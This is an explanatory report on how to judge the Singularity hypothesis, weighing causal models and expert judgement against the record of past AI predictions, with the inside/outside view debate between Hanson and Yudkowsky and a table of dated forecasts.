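# Judging the Singularity hypothesis: the underlying science or the record of past predictions

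## The Singularity hypothesis and two ways of judging it

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving machine intelligence will cause a very rapid and radical change in civilisation. The argument is that if people ever build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is better than they are at designing AI systems, it could design a better system than any person could, and that system could design a better one again. Statisticians, computer scientists, inventors and philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and many have predicted when the change will happen. Some of the predicted dates have passed without it happening, and two of the best known fall around 2030.

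People disagree about which evidence should count most in judging the hypothesis. Some rely mainly on the science of AI, that is, causal models of how the technology improves and the judgement of those who study it. Others rely mainly on the record of how past predictions, forecasters and trends turned out.

Anyone who still pictures AI as it was in 2020 will misjudge both kinds of evidence. As of December 2026, the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. They also write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

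### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The term now means a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster than the last. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

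The word "singularity" came into wide use through Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a date range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

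Unlike most forecasters, Vinge also described what would happen if his prediction failed. Hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it. People would own some very powerful machines, but superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) gives his definition of the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it permanently transforms human life. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so progress is exponential. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity, in which people merge with AI, around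 2045. He kept to that schedule nearly twenty years later in *The Singularity is Nearer*. By his figures, a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, or a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months.

### Three meanings of one word

These men did not all mean the same thing by the Singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

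- **Intelligence explosion** is Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop and feeds on itself.
- **Accelerating change** is Kurzweil's. Technological change speeds up along smooth curves, and in the strong version people can read off those curves when a given technology will arrive.
- **The event horizon** is Vinge's. Once minds smarter than ours are shaping events, people can no longer predict what happens, because to know what such a mind would do you would have to be at least as smart.

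Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three claims together. The claims support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's hardware curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon claim that the future beyond that point is unpredictable and the intelligence explosion claim that progress would speed up.

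The versions of the Singularity hypothesis also call for different evidence. Anyone with data on prices and performance can check for accelerating change today, and people did so long before computers. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, retell the case of the historian Henry Adams, who started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction and went on to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. An intelligence explosion is harder to check in advance because the feedback loop cannot begin until machines do the research. The event horizon, if it exists, limits what anyone can say about life after the Singularity, but people can still forecast the date.

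In the Singularity hypothesis as defined above, Good's loop is the cause. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, also treats this as the core sense of the word and distinguishes it from a very strict sense in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

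Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, breaks the hypothesis into a quantity (the general intelligence of artificial agents), a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will last until it causes a fundamental break in human history. Exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a fixed percentage each year, may be too slow to count as a singularity. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and 20 years even if the quantity doubles every two years. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

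In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh notes that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale, since the same progress is a straight line when measured logarithmically. There is no agreed unit of intelligence. Recent versions of the hypothesis avoid part of this problem by focusing on the pace of AI progress and what drives it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes loops in which AI improves its own software, chip design, and chip production. It predicts that AI will take over the software work first and chip production last. The software loop also has the shortest delays, the time it takes to train a new model, while chip production has to wait for new factories. The paper considers whether the software loop could drive an explosion alone or would need the others.

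### Whether and when

Chalmers's restatement of Good's argument is useful because every step has its own clock. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
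3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long, unless something like a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much looser timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than one half.

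A timeline, meaning a forecast of the date by which a stated level of AI will exist, usually concerns step 1, but the hypothesis depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. Good's deadline passed at the end of the twentieth century without making his argument any better or worse. Similarly, if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil expects, whether an explosion follows will still be an open question. Many people hold mixed positions. According to the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, Walsh does not deny that machines may become superhuman and doubts only that runaway growth would result. Yampolskiy himself weighs similar arguments and leans towards the singularity happening. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth claims.

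The separation has a limit. If believers move the date each time it passes, no evidence can count against their claim. A long run of missed dates should lower confidence in the reasoning that produced them, and some of that reasoning also supports steps 2 and 3.

### What counts as science and what counts as record

The science takes two forms, causal models and expert judgement. A causal model derives what should happen from facts about what drives AI progress, such as the supply of computation and research effort. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, write that such models are standard in physics but often unavailable elsewhere, because people outside the hard sciences rarely understand the causes well enough. Where a complete model is missing, a domain expert, someone with professional knowledge of the subject being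 forecast, estimates what the model would have supplied.

How much to trust that judgement depends on the knowledge behind it. A MIRI review of AI forecasting compares AI researchers with astronomers, who can predict eclipses decades or centuries ahead because they have a nearly complete causal model of the solar system. AI researchers have nothing like it. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's raw power, while another minority suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. The political scientists Fisher and Severini go further and argue that experts disagree about transformative AI mainly because they hold different views of history and technological change, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. That seems right for the largest questions, but it is less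 persuasive for narrower ones where technical knowledge helps, such as how much a given increase in computation will improve a model.

The record comes in three forms, which people often run together:

- **Past predictions about AI.** One can compare the dates that people gave with what happened. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* recalls that Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate, announced in 1965 that machines would within twenty years do any work a man can do.
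- **The scored accuracy of particular forecasters**, or their track record. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers mark predictions that Kurzweil had made in an earlier book. The predictions came out surprisingly well, although Kurzweil's own marking of them was very inaccurate.
- **Past trends in the world**, such as the falling price of computation. A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, and may come to grief when the cause gives out. Thorstad's example is a famous model of 1960 in which hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026.

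Actual arguments combine these approaches. Armstrong and colleagues found that Kurzweil treats biological evolution, technology and computing as a single past pattern, uses a hardware trend as input to a causal model, and relies on his own expertise to connect the parts of his argument.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells a story that contains most of the terms forecasters use. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished,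 and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on, but the book took eight years and nobody ever used it.

The estimate of about two years was an **inside view**, a forecast based on the causes at work in the particular case. Fox's second answer was an **outside view**, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. The similar teams were the **reference class**, and their 40 per cent failure rate was a **base rate**, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then adjusting for what is special about the case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the adjusted forecast should have been slightly worse than the base rate.

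**Calibration** is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If Fox had given a hundred such teams a 40 per cent chance of failure each, and about forty had failed, he would have been well calibrated. One textbook is not enough evidence to judge his calibration, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes broader evidence: Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

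Fox was the domain expert and knew the record, but his estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's until Kahneman asked him a different question. The same person can therefore use either the inside or the outside view. Fox's reference class was easy to choose because other teams had written curricula, but a machine that improves itself has no obvious reference class. One forecaster may group it with earlier promises about AI and another with earlier industrial revolutions, and they will get very different base rates.

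### Evidence on both sides

Supporters and critics of the Singularity hypothesis have each drawn on both the underlying science and the record of past predictions.

| | In favour of the hypothesis | Against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **The science** | Scaling trends: AI systems have kept improving as developers train them with more computation | Diminishing returns: each further advance takes more research effort than the last |
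| **The record** | Recent forecasts of AI progress that were too slow | Decades of failed dates for human-level AI |

The same facts can even belong in more than one cell. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is one of Kurzweil's favourite examples of acceleration. Thorstad cites it as evidence of diminishing returns, because chip makers kept it going only by using ever more money and labour.

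*Humanity in the Age of AI*, an essay from December 2025, treats sixty years without an intelligence explosion as strong evidence against one. It also reports that experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. The experiments are better evidence than the sixty years. For most of that time no machine could do AI research, so Good's self-improvement loop could not have started, and its absence tells us little. However, the experiments predate the models of 2026.

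Sceptics have a record as well. Around 2014 Popular Science quoted the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam as saying that AI was not trending towards general ability at all and that engineers were only building better specialised systems. He pointed out that Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could not play chess. This fairly described the machines he knew, but within about ten years a single general-purpose model could write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into working code.

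## The dispute over inside and outside views

People who want to judge the Singularity hypothesis by the record of past predictions often say psychology has found that forecasters do better with the outside view than with the inside view. The evidence comes from textbooks, student theses and Christmas shopping. In 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing about whether this finding also applies to machines that improve themselves, and others have since joined in.

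### What the experiments found

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they forecast from their own plans and neglect the statistics of past cases. This makes their forecasts too optimistic, as happened with Kahneman's textbook team. Kahneman and Lovallo hold that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply the two views with equal skill. People still resist the outside view because ignoring what makes a case special can look irresponsible.

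The **planning fallacy** is the belief that your own project will go to plan, even though you know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in the theses they were finishing. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible. *Planning Fallacy* describes another study in which students named a date by which they were 99 per cent sure of finishing a project, and only 45 per cent finished by then.

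The thesis students' inside-view predictions were still informative. Students who predicted they would take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but most finished later than they had predicted.

The Christmas study compared two groups of shoppers. One group described where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. The other group only said when they expected to finish, and their average answer was four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. This shows that detailed planning makes people more optimistic, but the study did not test forecasts based on earlier years.

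Buehler and colleagues tested that more directly. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled when they had finished similar assignments, which was typically about a day before the deadline. Another group also wrote a plausible story in which they finished this assignment at their usual time.

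| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. Linking it to the new task removed the students' optimism, but their individual forecasts were no more accurate, because they now erred about equally in both directions. If they had copied their own record, they would have been far too pessimistic. The researchers concluded that they did not yet have compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own performance to improve their estimates.

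These experiments support a weaker claim than people usually take from them. Attention to the past can remove optimism, but whether it makes a forecast more accurate depends on how well the past cases match the new one. The bias also seems limited to people forecasting their own work. Other students who predicted how long the tutorial would take someone else were too pessimistic, with an average prediction of 8.5 days against an actual 6.8. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt a company's promised date for its own product, but a weaker reason to doubt a philosopher's forecast of what other people will build.

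### The 2005 exchange

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, raised the idea on extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken.

Yudkowsky (2005), in a reply also titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He argued that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die, where the same process produces every result and no result affects the next. Comparisons that don't meet this standard are analogies, and people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when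 AI would arrive, and no good way to put a number on the date.

Hanson had suggested using as a reference class all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. One could then count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought this class was already biased, because Hanson had a good idea of what he would find when he chose it. He asked why one should not use all predictions about technology instead, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He also objected that nobody had a ready-made list of cases, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the examples that suited their thesis. With Kahneman's textbook, by contrast, the reference class was obvious before anyone had an answer in mind.

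Hanson replied the same day that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition, and had warned that people wrongly treat important problems as unique. He argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed to simple linear models, which add up a few measured features of a case and often beat expert intuition.

A researcher can limit the bias that worried Yudkowsky by setting the rules for inclusion before collecting any cases. Hanson's point about linear models is less convincing. People can show that those models work by checking them against many similar cases with known outcomes. Nobody had such data for supposedly unique events, so the models' success elsewhere is little evidence that a crude outside view of AI would work.

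### Plato on the outside view

In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) treated the Singularity as the next in a short series of jumps in the rate of growth, after animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From the earlier jumps, he estimated that the economy might come to double every week or two. But he rejected Yudkowsky's picture of a single AI project overtaking everyone else, because the gains from recent jumps had spread across whole regions. He added that people who reject outside views usually claim that their own case is exceptional, as investors did during the dotcom boom.

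Yudkowsky answered the next day with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato argues that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death, and our souls must survive in the house of Hades. When the other speaker, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon says that one could just as well compare a life to a candle, which burns out and does not light again. He also points out that the first Moon landing required engineers to calculate in detail how a new machine would behave. Plato replies that we trust engineers' calculations only because such calculations have worked before.

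The dialogue divides forecasting problems by how much people know about them:

- Where engineers understand every part, detailed models work even if nobody has built the whole before.
- Where people have done a task many times but cannot calculate the result, as with writing textbooks, past cases work better.
- Where a process is new and poorly understood, there may be no good method, and the best that people can do is avoid overconfidence.

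Hanson (2008), in *Parsing The Parable*, protested that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best one. He thought inside and outside views were typically of about equal value. He also argued that uncertainty weakens both, because people who know too little to choose the right past cases probably also know too little to choose the right causes for a model. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that their theory should be trusted because nothing like the Singularity has happened before.

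### A class with no successes

In January 2010 a contributor called taw posted a blunt version of the sceptical argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, taw (2010) grouped the Singularity with all beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and wrote that this huge class has a success rate of 0 per cent. Anyone who disagreed, taw argued, should either find a convincing reference class in which such things are likely or explain how they could forecast reliably where the outside view fails.

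A commenter called Roko explained why this kind of reasoning sometimes works. When people group cases by features they can see, they usually also group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. The method fails when a new case shares only the visible feature. Another commenter, Rolf Andreassen, showed how much the conclusion depends on the grouping, using cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), which taw had dismissed in the same way. No other promise of eternal life has succeeded, but cryonics can also be grouped with heart transplants and CPR as a technology that reverses what doctors once considered death. Andreassen then criticised his own grouping because all his examples involved the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain.

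Even an unbroken run of failures does not give a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a limited record, puts the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 2 per cent after 48 failures and 0.2 per cent after 498. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance, which is what is in dispute. The count of zero is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction that everyone will die, and because a class made up of beliefs leaves out world-changing developments that nobody predicted, such as farming.

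Yudkowsky asked whether the same rule would have dismissed the Wright brothers, since all earlier attempts at powered flight had failed. taw replied that highly unusual things do happen but people can rarely predict them, however obvious they look afterwards, and gave the fall of the Soviet Union as an example. One commenter objected that everyone he knew in the intelligence community in the late 1980s had expected it within ten years. Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. After making enquiries, the commenter could report only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them partly after the fact.

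So taw's rule allows for the first aeroplane, since it gives each attempt a low chance of success rather than none, and a forecaster who followed it would have been right about almost every inventor. But a low chance for each attempt is little guide to whether anyone will ever succeed, which is the more important question for the Singularity. The rule also cannot distinguish flight from perpetual motion, which had an equally bad record. Anyone could see that birds fly, while physics gives independent reasons to think that a perpetual motion machine cannot work. A forecaster who ignores such facts to avoid the inside view discards the best evidence available.

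### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky had recommended the outside view in *Planning Fallacy* for projects broadly similar to earlier ones. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) explained why he would not extend it to AI. He objected above all to people who invoke the outside view to end an argument, as if further reasoning about the case could only make the forecast worse.

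Sometimes it is reasonable to stop, as in his example of homework. Suppose researchers have records of when many students planned to finish their assignments and when they did. A new student plans to finish eight days before the deadline. She planned to finish her last three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished them one or two days early. The researchers can predict that she will finish one day early and ignore her reasons for thinking this time will be different. The past cases are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and much the same forces are probably at work each time, so the new case is like another ball drawn "from the same big barrel".

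This condition is stricter than it sounds. The tutorial that Buehler and colleagues set looked like an ordinary short assignment, yet students finished it days earlier than one would have predicted from their own records. If past coursework can be a misleading guide to a similar assignment, a comparison between farming and self-improving AI needs much more support than the planning studies can provide. Those studies show that students should distrust their plans, but not that extrapolating from a few jumps in economic growth is better than arguing from how AI works.

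Outside views have done well over longer periods too. A commenter on taw's post called Larks mentioned fears that coal would run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. The details looked alarming each time, but a forecaster who ignored them and expected ordinary economic growth would have been right. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who relied on precedent would have missed nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet. Larks replied that none of these had changed the long-run growth rate. They were disagreeing about what to forecast. Past trends can predict total output well without predicting the inventions that produce it, and the Singularity hypothesis is about both.

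### Reference class tennis

When no set of past cases is the obvious comparison, people can keep answering each other's comparisons with different ones. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". taw had compared the Singularity to failed prophecies and expected nothing to happen. Hanson had compared it to the arrival of farming and industry and expected the whole economy to speed up. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, and would expect a change so large that most forecasts would understate it. Someone will be able to say afterwards that the outcome resembled their chosen cases, but that doesn't help anyone choose between the forecasts now.

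Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the **reference class problem**. Every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome may be common in one and rare in another. In Kahneman's example, if all you know about a woman is that she lives in New York, your best guess at her height is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should guess higher.

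Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version is about which of the competing numbers is the real probability. Hájek thinks he can dissolve this one, because every probability is conditional on something. For example, a woman has one chance of being over six feet tall given that she is a New Yorker and another given that she is also the mother of a basketball player, and the two don't conflict. The epistemological version is about which number to rely on when deciding what to do, and he concedes that this problem remains. It affects any theory of probability that is informative enough to guide what people believe and do.

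For the woman in New York, a researcher could measure other basketball players' mothers. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its classic statement, likewise recommended that when a case falls into two classes that suggest different answers, we collect data on cases that belong to both. This is not much help with the Singularity. Many people have prophesied a new world, and many technologies have improved quickly for reasons their makers understood, but far fewer prophecies were based on such a technology. A machine that takes over its own design may be the only case of its kind.

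### How well grounded are the abstractions?

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation, and had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He also described their disagreement differently, placing inside and outside views on a continuum and emphasizing the kind of abstraction a forecaster uses and how well grounded it is. In his account, an outside view relies on features near the surface, whose value is widely known, while an inside view relies on features further inside the process and on longer chains of inference.

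Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end conversations, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so. He did not see how the discussion should continue if Hanson could win just by saying that his abstractions were closer to the surface. He proposed listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can infer from them about the future event. He thought this would make the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI look weak. Hanson wanted to examine the labels by asking what detail "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why it is safe to leave it out, and how other people have fared when they used these concepts.

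These proposals work well together, and they expose weaknesses in every position. Hanson's growth rates are measurable, but he has only a handful of cases, and a population of hunters is very different from an industrial economy. "Belief in a coming new world" describes what people believed but not the causes they had in mind. "Self-improving" was the least grounded term in 2010, when no machine could do AI research. People can now measure how much AI systems speed up the design of their successors, so Hanson's questions are easier to answer.

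### Checking a persuasive theory

Yudkowsky preferred causal reasoning to analogies, but he expected it to yield only weak and vague predictions. One was that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly in one place, without the whole world economy speeding up alongside it. He also argued in 2008 that Moore's law depends on engineers thinking about chips. He expected progress to speed up if minds that run a million times faster took over the work, but he could not say by how much.

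A reader pointed out that computers were already helping to design chips, and that each generation needed more of this help just to keep progress steady. Yudkowsky had left out that the problems get harder. This does not refute him, because a millionfold increase in thinking speed would be a much bigger change than better design software. He had felt so sure of the argument that he said he would be indignant if it turned out to be wrong.

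*The Outside View's Domain* offers two safeguards against a mistaken causal theory. The first is that a forecaster should reach even a tentative conclusion only when the causal evidence is extremely lopsided. The second is that people can eventually test disputed claims about causes, unlike disputed claims about resemblances. The first is weak because the person who finds the theory persuasive also decides whether the evidence is lopsided. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) pairs Yudkowsky's position with Hanson's warning that people can invent new mechanisms and theories far too easily. The second works only if the theory predicts something that people can check in time. A forecast that AI will "eventually" take off has no deadline, so no amount of waiting can refute it.

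The better safeguard is to trust detailed reasoning from people whose detailed reasoning has worked before. Yudkowsky gave this rule to Plato, the character he was arguing against in the dialogue. When Yudkowsky described on LessWrong his method of looking for deep patterns and projecting them forward, a commenter called Dustin rightly asked, "Have you had any successes?" A causal theory of AI can build a track record through predictions about the next year, such as how much a new model will improve or how much research it will speed up. Successful predictions would not prove an intelligence explosion, but repeated failures would be a good reason to distrust the theory's longer forecasts.

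### One phrase for many methods

By 2021 people were using the phrase "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, had once urged people to use the outside view far more than came naturally to them, but in June of that year he asked them to stop using the phrase. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or to the crowd, and adjusting an estimate by feel to correct for a suspected bias. Some used it for the sense that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of AI timelines both among the things people call outside views and among the things they call inside views.

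Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people gave other methods the credibility of reference classes by calling them outside views too. Kahneman and Lovallo's reasons for looking at the statistics of similar cases do not support a hunch that the Singularity sounds weird, even if someone calls that hunch an outside view. Kokotajlo thought that each method had its uses, but he wanted people to name the one they were using so that others could ask, for example, which reference class they had chosen and why.

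Some readers thought Kokotajlo was going too far. One said that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough, since there are always several. Yudkowsky expected people to take the advice, call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting", and go on picking the class that gave the answer they wanted. The Effective Altruism Forum, where Kokotajlo published his essay, cites it in a reference entry called *Inside vs. outside view*, which still gives "reference class forecasting" as another name for the outside view.

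## The record of dated predictions about AI

When critics of the Singularity hypothesis name a reference class, they often choose earlier predictions about AI. People have been predicting dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The table below lists the best-known of these predictions, along with some by people who thought they had found something AI could not do. The Turing test, which Kurzweil uses as his milestone, requires a machine to pass for a person in written conversation.

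| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Taube, 1961 | Computers cannot have the intuition that translation needs | Never | By 2014 programs could translate most passages understandably |
| Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will have the technical ability to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 or 1985 | Missed |
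| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" within the twentieth century | 2000 | Missed |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers offer "nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent" | Never | Digital computers now do the work described at the start of this report |
| Minsky, 1967 | Within a generation, "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed |
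| Moravec, 1988 | "Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | 2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, repeatedly | "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029"; the Singularity around 2045 | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
| Naam, about 2014 | AI is not trending towards general ability | No date | General-purpose models arrived within about ten years |

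### The predictions in context

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, traced many of the early predictions to their original texts and found that people often exaggerate them. Herbert Simon, for example, made his famous prediction in 1960, five years before the date people usually give. Simon also said that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. He was still wrong about what machines would be technically able to do.

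The chess and Moravec quotations come from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website that lists missed and open predictions but no successful ones. Some of its verdicts are debatable. It marks Vinge's prediction as false because he wrote "within thirty years" in 1993, although the same paper gave a range that runs to 2030. The site also includes a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon for months.

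Early predictions were optimistic even if the doubtful quotations are excluded. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted that the intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Sceptics were more accurate when they predicted that AI would take a long time than when they predicted that it would never happen. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any then in use. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted in 1965 that optimism about AI would fade, and Armstrong and colleagues say he had good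 reasons, such as the difficulty computers would have with ambiguous language. But he also thought that computers might be close to a limit, and looked to non-digital machines for further progress. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus sometimes wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the day. His criticism of those methods was largely right, but it was a poor guide to what computers would do with other methods.

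### Armstrong and Sotala's database

Famous quotations are a poor sample of predictions because many of them became famous for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

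Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people gave dates only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used those dates unchanged, because the list had few of either, in roughly equal numbers. Some cases still required judgement. "Within thirty years", written in 1993, becomes 2008 if read as a range and 2023 if read as a deadline.

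The predictions were often fifty years apart. Excluding dates after 2100, their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 26 years. With this much disagreement, most of the dates must be badly wrong, whenever AI arrives. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, accepts in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that many individual predictions must be off by decades, but says that together they may still be informative.

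Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They compared 62 predictions they classed as expert with 33 they classed as non-expert, and the waiting times looked almost identical. This finding was based on a mistake, but it became a popular argument against trusting AI researchers.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the two men had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column showed how someone had reached a prediction, and one of its eight options was "expert authority". That option seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. The two men therefore counted Darrach, the *Life* reporter, as an expert and any AI researcher who argued from a model as a non-expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared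 in both groups.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that publishing the data had allowed someone to find the error. He still thought experts were bad at predicting when AI would arrive. They disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and psychologists' work on expertise suggests that this skill is hard to learn.

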